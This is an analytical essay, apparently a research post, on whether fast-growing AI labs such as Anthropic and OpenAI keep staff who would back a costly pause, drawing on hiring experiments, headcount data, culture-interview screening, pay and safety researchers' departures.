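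A screen can also favour the right people too weakly. In the invented lab that grows from 1,000 to 5,000 staff, 45% of the newcomers would have to support a pause to bring the whole workforce to 50%. If 30% of applicants are supporters, the lab must hire them at about 1.9 times the rate of everyone else. In Zambia, an applicant with no outstanding qualities had about a 9% chance of selection. Being among the three most prosocial candidates at a health post added three to seven points, making an applicant roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely to get the job. Those panels included three members of the local health committee, who may well have known the applicants. A lab's interviewers would need to favour supporters more strongly than that, while judging strangers on an opinion that applicants can easily disguise.

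### Advertising a good cause

An employer can also change who applies by advertising its social responsibility. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) reports an experiment in which the researchers created a firm and hired real workers. Advertising the firm's social responsibility raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% increase in wages would have. Advertising social responsibility and raising wages also worked better together than separately. A lab that advertises safety and pays very well may therefore attract many people who want both, and they might struggle to say which mattered more.

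A larger pool of applicants isn't necessarily a more committed one. Many people like to work for a company with a good reputation but would still object if its good works threatened their jobs. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 workers, in which 20% more employees shirked their main task when their firm introduced social responsibility. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. An employee who thinks of her lab as the responsible one may likewise feel less need to object when it races, but the experiment did not measure dissent.

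In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues examined recruitment, community monitoring and financial incentives for public-service workers in Sierra Leone. They found that monitoring and incentives mattered, but recruitment made little difference. For a lab, that would suggest focusing more on what staff gain or lose from a pause once they are employed.

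### People who think the work is wrong

Some people think building frontier AI is dangerous and wouldn't do it, or would do it only for a lot of money. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied this kind of reluctance in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using surveys, labour-market records and a laboratory experiment. They found that work people regard as immoral pays more, and that people who mind acting immorally less are more likely to do it. The labour-market records show only a correlation, since such jobs may pay well for other reasons, but the laboratory experiment also produced a premium.

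*Can Firms Pay Less and Get More...By Doing Good* (Burbano 2014) reports two field experiments in online labour marketplaces, in which some of an employer's socially responsible activities affected how much pay workers asked for. If workers adjust the pay they ask for because they like a cause, they may also do so because they fear one.

For AI, this would mean that labs fill up with people who are relaxed about the danger, because those who worry stay away. But by the same logic, high pay has the opposite effect from the one in Uganda. Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified to work at a lab. A hundred want to make AI safer from the inside and would join for $200,000 a year. Another 600 have no strong feelings and would join for $300,000. The last 300 think the work is dangerous and would join only for $400,000. Everyone in the first and last groups would back a costly pause, as would 60 people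 in the middle group.

If the lab hires everyone willing to come, an offer of $250,000 attracts only the 100 safety-minded engineers, all of whom support a pause. At $350,000 it hires 700 engineers, of whom 160, or 23%, support one. At $450,000 it hires all 1,000, and support rises to 46% because the higher pay attracts some of the objectors.

The figures are invented, and the rise at the end is less certain than the rest. Some objectors would refuse any salary, and those who accept may talk themselves out of their objections or come to value their shares more than they expected. But the example shows why an outsider can't tell from a lab's high salaries alone whether its staff are careless about risk. The salaries could be a premium paid to people who are uneasy, a reward for people who aren't, or just what rivals offer.

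### How far the results carry over to a lab

Pay in these experiments was far below what a lab offers. The Zambian post started at $290 a month, and the two Mexican wages were at about the 65th and 80th percentiles of local pay. A lab's offer may include shares worth enough to change a person's life, and we cannot learn how that affects the mix of applicants from an experiment with a one-third pay rise.

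High pay also removes the condition that produced the reassuring result in Zambia. The civil service paid brilliant and mediocre assistants the same, so the most able applicants were giving something up. A lab can pay its best researchers more than almost anyone else would, so they needn't care about the mission to apply, and choosing the most talented applicants would no longer also select the most committed. The argument still partly applies to people who turn down a better offer elsewhere to join a lab. It applied more in the labs' early years, when working at one was riskier.

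"Mission" is also harder to define at an AI lab. Zambian recruits who cared about their community wanted fewer sick children, and so did the government that hired them. A lab's mission attracts both people who are worried about AI and people who are enthusiastic about it, and they would disagree about pausing AI development. An advert about safety might attract more of the worried applicants, but these experiments measured general concern for others, so they don't show how many more.

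None of the experiments measured whether workers would accept their employer losing money for the sake of its mission. The nearest evidence is a finding from Uganda, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, that promoters who earned less than they expected were 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. Staff who joined a lab for its shares might also leave in response to a costly pause, and they might include engineers the lab needed in order to resume.

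What people value in a job can also change after they join. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues gave each new recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the job's benefits. At first, recruits from the career-poster districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did. Twenty-two months later, after a year of shared training, the difference had gone. The recruits who had answered the call to serve had raised the weight they gave to careers by 27% and cut the weight on service by 15%, while the career recruits hardly changed. The service recruits had learned during training that the job came with a career ladder, so their shift may reflect new information rather than weaker ideals. An AI lab employee who joined for the mission likewise learns more about the job's financial rewards each time her shares are revalued.

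## How fast the labs have grown and what kinds of staff they hired

The invented lab grew from 1,000 people to 5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown more than fivefold since the end of 2023. The Information, a technology news site, counted 770 employees at OpenAI late that year, up from 375 in February, and 300 at Anthropic, up from 85 at the start of the year. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, also grew quickly, from 150 people to 275 over the same months.

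The best later figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the filing gives a workforce of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies just under 2,000 employees in September 2025. The OpenAI figure is older and less certain. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

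| Lab | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press count |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press count |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Unnamed sources in the press |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | Unnamed sources in the press |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press count |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | about 300 | Press count |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company filing |
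| Anthropic | September 2025 | just under 2,000 | Calculated from the filing |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 | Company filing |

The table leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit because both belong to much larger companies, whose total headcounts give little information about the people who build the models.

On these figures, OpenAI has slightly more than doubled each year since late 2023 and Anthropic has nearly tripled. Anthropic's growth was uneven. Contrary Research, which writes reports on private companies for investors, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. But Anthropic then doubled in the first nine months of 2025 and added about 3,300 people net over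 the following year. At that rate, roughly every three and a half months it added as many people as it had employed when Amodei spoke.

Revenue grew even faster, by about 1,200% over the year to September 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. A pause that stopped sales would therefore cost Anthropic nearly five times as much revenue per employee as it would have a year earlier. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, notes that the company partly credits its own use of Claude for the increase, because employees can direct several AI agents on work that once needed a larger team. If that is right, Anthropic would have hired even more people without automation, and its early staff would now be a smaller share of the workforce.

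### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for Anthropic's size in mid-2026 differ by almost a factor of two. The Information gave around 3,000 employees in May. Revelio Labs, which estimates companies' workforces from outside data, gave 4,747 for June. In late August, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gave the figure as "more than 2,500 employees".

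Going by the prospectus, Anthropic had about 3,650 employees in mid-May 2026, 4,100 at the end of June and 4,800 in late August, assuming it grew at a steady rate between September 2025 and September 2026. On this rough estimate, The Information's number was a couple of months out of date, Revelio's was about 15% too high, and Fore's was about half the actual headcount. Fore's wording is still literally true, but 2,500 fits the company's size around the start of 2026. Press counts probably lag when a company grows this fast, because reporters reuse the last figure they have.

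Revelio's estimates were far too high in the early years, at 729 for the end of 2023, when Anthropic had about 300 people, and 1,341 for the end of 2024, when it had about 940. Because the error shrank over time, the series understates growth. Revelio estimates that Anthropic grew by 84% in 2024, when it tripled. It also places 133 employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, which is more people than it finds in Western Europe or East Asia. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) describes an expansion elsewhere, with more than 100 new positions across Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo. Revelio may be counting contractors, or people whose online profiles name the company for some other reason.

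Contrary Research reports 1,097 employees in 2025 and calls this a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. This conflicts with The Information's figure of 85 at the start of 2023.

The company filing deserves the most trust, since US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus. Its figure of 940 is also close to the 950 Amodei gave a few weeks earlier, in November 2024. Reports of OpenAI's March 2026 figure all rely on one Financial Times article, which cited two unnamed people. *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI had not responded. The figure of 4,500 staff is plausible, but the 8,000 is only a plan, which OpenAI may have missed or changed.

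### How many of the early staff could still be there

A lab's growth limits its share of long-serving staff. If it had *N*₀ employees at an earlier date and has *N*₁ now, at most *N*₀/*N*₁ of its current staff can have been there then. The share is lower if any of the earlier employees have left.

| Staff employed in | As a share of staff in | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 (375) | March 2026 | 8% |
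| OpenAI, late 2023 (770) | March 2026 | 17% |
| Anthropic, late 2023 (300) | September 2026 | 6% |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 (940) | September 2026 | 18% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 (just under 2,000) | September 2026 | 37% |

If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, the people who worked there in late 2023 will make up less than 10% of its staff. Nearly all of them threatened to leave when the board fired Sam Altman. They could still cause trouble for a board today, especially if they include people who run model training, but they could no longer threaten to leave the company with almost no staff.

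EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky puts median employee tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, which he inferred from the company's age and growth. His estimate is close to the ceiling implied by growth of 170% a year. A company growing at that rate doubles in about eight and a half months, so if nobody left, half of its staff would have been there for less than that. Departures would make the median shorter still, because the lab has to replace the people who leave.

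At least 63% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous year. If each employee's Class E stock carries an equal vote, these newer employees hold a majority of the employee vote.

If all 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 are still there, 4,360 of its 5,300 staff were hired later. If all 940 would back a costly pause, 39% of the later hires would have to agree for support to reach half of the staff. If none of the 940 would, 61% of the later hires would have to. If some of the 940 have left, both figures move closer to 50%. So whatever the longer-serving staff believe, a majority for a pause requires support from at least 39% of the people hired since the start of 2025.

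Kedrosky argues that early and recent hires are in very different financial positions because they received stock at different prices. According to IBTimes UK, holders of the Anthropic options outstanding in June 2026 can buy shares at an average of $2.89, and the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November. If a pause halved the share price to $41.50, someone with options at $2.89 would still be about $39 ahead on each one, while someone who accepted $400,000 of stock at $83 would have $200,000 left. The early employee would probably lose more money, but the recent one would lose half of what she had been promised, so it isn't obvious which would object more. The prospectus does not show what individual employees hold.

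### Engineers, salespeople and everyone else

The Financial Times reported that most of OpenAI's planned hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI was also recruiting specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses make better use of its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* connects the plan to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside other companies, which requires developers to work at the customer's site. None of these reports gives the number of hires for each kind of job, so it is unclear how many of the 3,500 extra employees would be researchers.

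Some of OpenAI's new staff join through acquisitions rather than by applying. In the weeks before the report, according to Tetley, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, an AI security start-up, and announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for programmers. Some employees who arrive this way may never have considered whether they wanted to work at a frontier lab. They can leave, but theories of sorting assume that staff chose to apply.

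Anthropic has published more about its mix of jobs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own workforce, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives many of the details. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over a year, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Applied to the headcounts for September 2025 and September 2026, which may not match the study's dates exactly, those shares give:

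| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | about 1,200 | about 2,970 | about 1,770 |
| Other staff | about 770 | about 2,330 | about 1,570 |

Anthropic's non-technical staff tripled in a year, but technical staff still made up slightly more than half of the net increase. At most about 40% of the technical staff of September 2026 can have been doing technical work there a year earlier. The equivalent maximum for non-technical staff is about a third.

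The change in job mix can therefore explain only a small part of any recent fall in support for a pause. Even if 60% of technical staff and only 20% of other staff supported one, a drop in the technical share from 61% to 56% would lower support across the company only from 44.4% to 42.4%. A difference between longer-serving and newer employees in the same kind of job could matter much more, because so many people in every kind of job are new. The mix may have changed more before 2025, as Anthropic went from a small research company to one with a large business selling Claude.

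New technical staff have also become more senior. Financial Express reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of everyone in its technical departments since early 2025. About a third of the machine-learning managers the company surveyed, and a fifth of the software engineering managers, said they were hiring less because of AI. Experienced recruits have often spent years at other technology companies and arrive with settled opinions about how fast a company should move. In Harrison and Carroll's model, growth does less damage to a culture when newcomers are easy to influence. Senior engineers may be harder to influence than graduates, and may get authority over important work sooner. But someone with a good career elsewhere can also resign or object more easily.

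Job adverts give more recent but less reliable evidence. Fore found more than 500 open roles at Anthropic in August 2026, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. These three groups make up only about 40% of the roles, and the rest could include many other engineers. One advert may also lead to several hires or none. Revelio counted 954 active postings for 2026, nearly twice Fore's number. The security roles matter to a pause for a different reason, since a lab short of security staff may reach a point where its own safety framework calls for more protection than it has.

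Revelio puts 36% of Anthropic's staff in sales and marketing, 35% in finance and operations and 29% in engineering. It has no separate group for research, and its definitions surely differ from Anthropic's, but its figures still put 71% of staff outside engineering, while Anthropic counts 44% as non-technical. Revelio also misjudged the total number of staff for years, so Anthropic's own split is the better guide.

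### From job records to opinions

The word "technical" covers both people who could halt a training run and people who build billing systems. Business Standard reported in September 2025 that Anthropic planned to expand its applied AI team fivefold that year to meet demand from abroad. Technical staff hired to serve customers may view a pause much as sales staff do, because it would hurt the same customers. None of these figures separates safety researchers from other technical staff, so they can't show whether safety teams have grown as fast as the rest of either lab.

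Job categories are also becoming less distinct. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's non-technical employees went from two coding sessions with AI agents a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, and one sales representative built their own dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Anthropic employees with at least a year's service were also 50% more likely to move between departments in any month of 2026 than in 2025. Someone hired for one team may now work in another, with different colleagues and more or less power over a pause.

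Even complete records of start dates and job titles would not show what employees think about pausing AI development. A researcher who joined in 2021 may believe that slowing down would give the lead to a worse company, while a salesperson who joined last month may have worried about AI for years and taken the first job she could get at a lab she trusted. Revelio publishes a measure of employee sentiment, which it rates as neutral and declining at Anthropic in 2026, but that could reflect long hours or a bad manager as easily as doubts about safety.

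Anthropic surveyed its employees in April 2026. *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of their answers about their work. About 27% said that Claude had made them more productive, and 20% said that their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time to see how their output changed once they adopted AI tools. Anthropic could learn more about its employees' views on pausing by adding a question to its survey and following their answers over time.

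## How the labs select for mission when they hire

Most of Anthropic's staff are recent hires who had to satisfy an interviewer about their values as well as their skills. If that interview reliably picks out people who would back a costly pause, Anthropic could grow quickly without much decline in the share of staff who would back one. But the interview may do little to slow that decline if well-prepared candidates can pass by giving the expected answers.

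### Anthropic's culture interview

Axios' *Scoop*, published on 24 August 2026, describes Anthropic's hiring process based on accounts from applicants and former staff. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. This may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

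Anthropic gives its culture interview to salespeople as well as researchers. *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)* (Pelaez, 2026), a guide from a coaching firm, places it in every round of interviews, whatever the role or seniority. Exponent, another coaching firm, warns that interviewers often ask about decisions the candidate would now handle differently. Anthropic's recruiters reportedly say more candidates fail this interview than any other stage. Coaching firms have a reason to make the interview sound difficult, but their descriptions match what applicants told Axios.

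Much of the job interview concerns character. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told ABC News that the company wants people who communicate well and are kind, curious and keen to help others, according to Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*. An engineer could have all these qualities and still think a pause in AI development would be a terrible mistake.

Even the question about the stock differs from asking whether a candidate would back a costly pause. It describes a permanent end to the business, so someone who would accept a six-month halt might still reject it. It also assumes that Anthropic's leaders have already decided to stop. A candidate who trusts them can say she would go along with that decision, but she may never press for a pause they oppose. The question is therefore a better test of whether staff would accept a pause from above than of whether they would demand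 one.

It also asks about feelings. One candidate wrote on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously about their workplaces, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a self-sustaining business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", they wrote. But few people would be happy to lose that much money, and this candidate might still have voted for the pause.

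Anthropic's longest-serving employees could do all of these interviews. If half of all candidates failed, hiring the roughly 3,300 people the company added in the year to September 2026 would have taken at least 6,600 interviews, or about 130 a week. A group of 130 veterans could have done them at one a week each. If interviewers favour people who think as they do, a small group of them could have a lasting influence on a much larger workforce. Axios doesn't report who nominates the interviewers or how long they have worked at Anthropic.

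### When the question about the stock began

Two former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the process, but posts on Blind show that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Both accounts could be true. The former employees may have left before 2025 or interviewed with colleagues who never used the question, since interviewers have some freedom over what they ask.

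The culture interview is older. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic had one from "day one". A Glassdoor review, *Software Engineer Interview* (2023), describes part of an earlier version. The candidate, who did not get an offer, complained that interviewers had asked about their personal beliefs on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. This single anonymous review suggests that Anthropic was already asking about candidates' beliefs in June 2023.

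The two questions would select different people. Asking about effective altruism would favour candidates who already belonged to a community concerned about AI, and newcomers would struggle to fake years of familiarity with its arguments. It would also exclude people who worry about AI but dislike the movement. The question about the stock is fairer to outsiders and closer to the choice staff might face, but someone new to the subject can answer it well after ten minutes' preparation.

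If Anthropic introduced the question in 2025, most of its current staff could have faced some version of it, while most of the early staff would not have. The change might mean that Anthropic was trying harder to find people who would accept a pause. It might equally mean that applicants had changed, and interviewers could no longer assume, as they once had, that applicants would accept one.

### Amodei's worry about newer staff

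Dario Amodei reportedly shares some of that concern. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (3 August 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later, Axios reported that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither quotes Amodei.

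He sounded more confident in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that everyone at Anthropic trusted that their colleagues were there for the right reason. Amodei said that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. With 2,500 people at the company, he could no longer do this person by person, so every two weeks he spoke to all of them for an hour from a three- or four-page document and took questions. He also wrote often in a Slack channel, partly to respond to worries staff raised in internal surveys.

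By the end of September the company had more than twice the 2,500 employees Amodei had mentioned, so his confidence in February and his reported doubts in August could both be sincere. A speech to the whole company can reach 5,000 people as easily as 300, so he has a way to influence newcomers even when they outnumber veterans. But it would move them towards his view of the mission, and he doesn't favour a pause.

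The reported worry drew ridicule. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that the engineer Gergely Orosz found it a strange complaint from a company that reportedly pays more than any other lab. Amodei might reply that Anthropic has to pay well to compete for the people it wants, and that it needs an interview about motives because its pay is high.

Researchers can also want both money and a pause. Axios reports that some are in a hurry to earn because they expect AI to automate much of their work, which would weaken their bargaining power. They would lose money from a pause that hurt their employer's shares, but an industry-wide slowdown might benefit them by extending the years in which their skills command a premium.

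### A worked example of screening

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lab and 200 of them (20%) would support a costly pause. If 80% of these supporters and 30% of the other applicants pass the culture interview, 160 supporters and 240 others get through. Supporters then make up 40% of those who pass, twice their share of applicants.

Then coaching raises the others' pass rate to 60%, while the supporters, who didn't need it, pass at the same rate as before. Now 480 others pass alongside the 160 supporters. The supporters' share of those who pass drops to 25%, only five percentage points above their share of applicants.

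The result depends on the ratio of the two pass rates:

supporters ÷ others among those who pass = (supporters ÷ others among applicants) × (supporters' pass rate ÷ others' pass rate)

Supporters are 2.7 times as likely as the others to pass before coaching and 1.3 times as likely after it. A lab can't restore the 40% just by failing more people, because halving both pass rates would leave the same mix of supporters and others among those who pass.

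Changes in who applies matter as much as coaching:

| Supporters among applicants | Others' pass rate | Supporters among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 13% |

If a lab becomes famous and attracts applicants who have never thought about AI risk, the share of applicants who support its mission could easily halve. An interview that was just as accurate as before would then let through about the same mix of people as an interview with heavily coached applicants did before the change.

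With these figures for the invented lab's 4,000 newcomers, support across the whole workforce would be 46% if the interview worked, 34% if coaching weakened it, and 30% if there were no interview. The 46% is probably optimistic, because the Zambian panels favoured the most prosocial candidates by a ratio of only about 1.3–1.7. At that ratio, between 25% and 30% of the people who pass would be supporters.

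Honesty can also count against a candidate in an interview. A supporter might admit to mixed feelings about losing everything, as the writer on Blind did, while a coached opponent expresses none. If this cut the supporters' pass rate to 60%, the same as everyone else's, the interview would not change the share of supporters among the candidates who pass.

Once Axios had described the question, anyone could prepare for it for free, but the article may also have deterred some people who would hate to work for a company that might destroy its own share price. If a quarter of the 800 others stayed away and the rest passed at the coached rate of 60%, supporters would make up 31% of those who passed. Whether the article helped or hurt Anthropic's screen depends on how many people it deterred and how many it helped prepare.

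### Whether a good answer costs anything

Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, as Fore notes, and others pay for mock interviews with engineers from the top labs. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview-preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000.

Paying for interview coaching shows how much a candidate wants the job but very little about why. Xataka's *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías*, an article on a Spanish technology site, argues that candidates who spend a fortune preparing for the culture interview have shown whether they want the mission or the salary. But the reported coaching covers interviews in general, including technical ones, and someone desperate to work on AI safety has as much reason to pay for help as someone who wants the money.

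Xataka's other, more serious objection is that a candidate can easily say in an interview that she would accept a worthless stake, but will find it harder to stand by that answer once the shares trade and OpenAI offers to double her pay. The answer separates sincere candidates from insincere ones only if it is harder for the insincere to give, and a candidate who doesn't yet own the stake gives up nothing by saying yes.

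After she joins, she has her own money at stake in the same question. At November's sale price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. An estimated 598 employees other than the founders had more than $100 million each. Some of them presumably gave good answers about the stock going to zero when it was worth far less. Now that the shares trade publicly, employees who are free to sell can also protect themselves against a pause by doing so, and would then have less reason to oppose one.

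Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay might test commitment to its mission better than the interview does, because turning down a lot of money is much harder than answering a question. Axios reports that candidates must accept the company's offer as it stands or decline it, so someone who wants the most money possible may go to a lab that will bid for her. Anthropic also declined to match Meta's offers in 2025. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's claim that many of his staff turned Meta down, and notes that Anthropic retained staff better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

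But employees who stayed also kept their Anthropic shares. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.35 trillion after it went public in November. Someone who turned down Meta in 2025 out of belief in the mission would have made the same choice as someone who expected the shares to rise sharply, and both would have done very well. A fixed offer would select for conviction only if it were clearly worse than the alternatives, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some senior software engineers, before any shares.

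Amodei also asks people who accept a job to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for a responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates have cited it. Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who need to show cultural fit to get the job will name the practice whether or not it mattered to them, which would mislead the other company. Candidates are under less pressure to please once they have accepted, but by then they may have repeated the reason so often that they believe it.

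If rivals do copy the practices, worried applicants will have less reason to prefer Anthropic. The share of its staff who support a slowdown might then fall as those applicants spread out among the labs. That spread could still help a coordinated slowdown, which needs support at several labs at once.

I think the interview probably has some effect, mostly by turning away people who are openly indifferent to safety or can't discuss it sensibly. It is less likely to detect a thoughtful, well-prepared candidate who would fight to keep the lab running.

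### What other labs look for

Anthropic's rivals also recruit with talk of a mission. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A recruit who took this seriously would have a reason to accept such a retreat despite heavy losses, but only if she trusted the project that was ahead. Google DeepMind describes its aim as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talks about giving everyone "personal superintelligence". A candidate could endorse either aim without ever having thought about stopping. There appear to be no public accounts of these three companies asking an interview question like Anthropic's.

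Leading researchers seem to treat the labs' missions as similar. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. Several of the researchers Meta had paid heavily to recruit soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios reports that researchers say they care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to work in their own way, as well as money. Others give personal reasons for moving. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, saying the role was taking a toll on her health, and reportedly returned to OpenAI days later.

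### What it means to be mission-driven

Even if Anthropic hired only people who truly believed in its mission, many of them might still oppose a costly pause. On its careers page, *Join the team*, the company calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", so what an employee would do about a pause depends on what she thinks the mission requires.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's mission gives staff reasons both to build AI and to avoid building it too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that failing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and so pushes others to be careful too. He acknowledges that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being in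 the lead also speeds up the field.

An employee who accepts this argument has a principled reason to oppose a pause that would make their lab fall behind, because the lab would then have less influence over the others. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that the industry must slow down. Screening for people who agree with him should therefore bring in many supporters of a coordinated slowdown and fewer supporters of a pause by Anthropic alone.

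He does add that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. The interview question describes something close to that situation. A candidate can sincerely say she would accept the stock going to zero if safety required it, and still oppose every pause anyone proposes because she never thinks safety requires one. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic would recognise when it needed to stop and then do so.

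Anthropic's staff may have learned from its past decisions that the company can afford to be cautious. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack skills. But after the dispute with the military, its Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts, and Axios notes that it isn't clear whether these choices reduced revenue overall. Employees who remember this might expect a pause to turn out well for the company too, and stop supporting it if it became clear that it wouldn't.

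In the screening example, the 240 people who got through without backing a costly pause may not have been lying. If half of them sincerely believed that the mission required the lab to stay at the frontier, a perfect lie detector would remove only the other 120. The lab would hire from 160 supporters and 120 sincere opponents, and 43% of its recruits would still oppose a costly pause. To tell supporters from sincere opponents, an interviewer could ask what evidence would persuade the candidate that the lab should stop while a rival carried on.

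## Accounts of changing culture and of who left

Interviews help decide who joins a lab, and departures also change the mix of staff. Several people who left OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly given their reasons, and some colleagues who stayed have responded. Nearly all of these people, including those who stayed, are researchers, so their accounts give little idea of what sales or support staff think.

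### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Fortune attributes their departure partly to concern that OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Amodei later said that arguing endlessly with another organisation's vision was "incredibly unproductive", according to Eastern Eye.

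OpenAI lost its head of research and several other people who disliked its direction, so support for caution there probably fell. Some of those who left started a second company that trains frontier models, and each lab could now point to the other as a rival that would carry on if it paused.

### OpenAI after ChatGPT

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024) describes how OpenAI prioritised speed after ChatGPT's release, courted developers and reached a $90 billion valuation in less than a year. It takes the staff's threat to quit over Sam Altman's firing as a sign that most of them preferred a conventional start-up, with shares that could be worth millions, to the cautious non-profit OpenAI had once been. It adds that most employees seemed content afterwards.

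Some of those who left worked on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist who had at first backed Altman's firing. Both resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

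Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, discusses this post alongside later resignations. Leike also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He was objecting to how OpenAI divided its resources, and more computing power for safety research might have resolved much of his complaint without any pause. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month and continued working on the same problem there.

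Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be first. That August he told Fortune that only about 16 people were left of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He thought they had given up one at a time rather than in a coordinated walkout.

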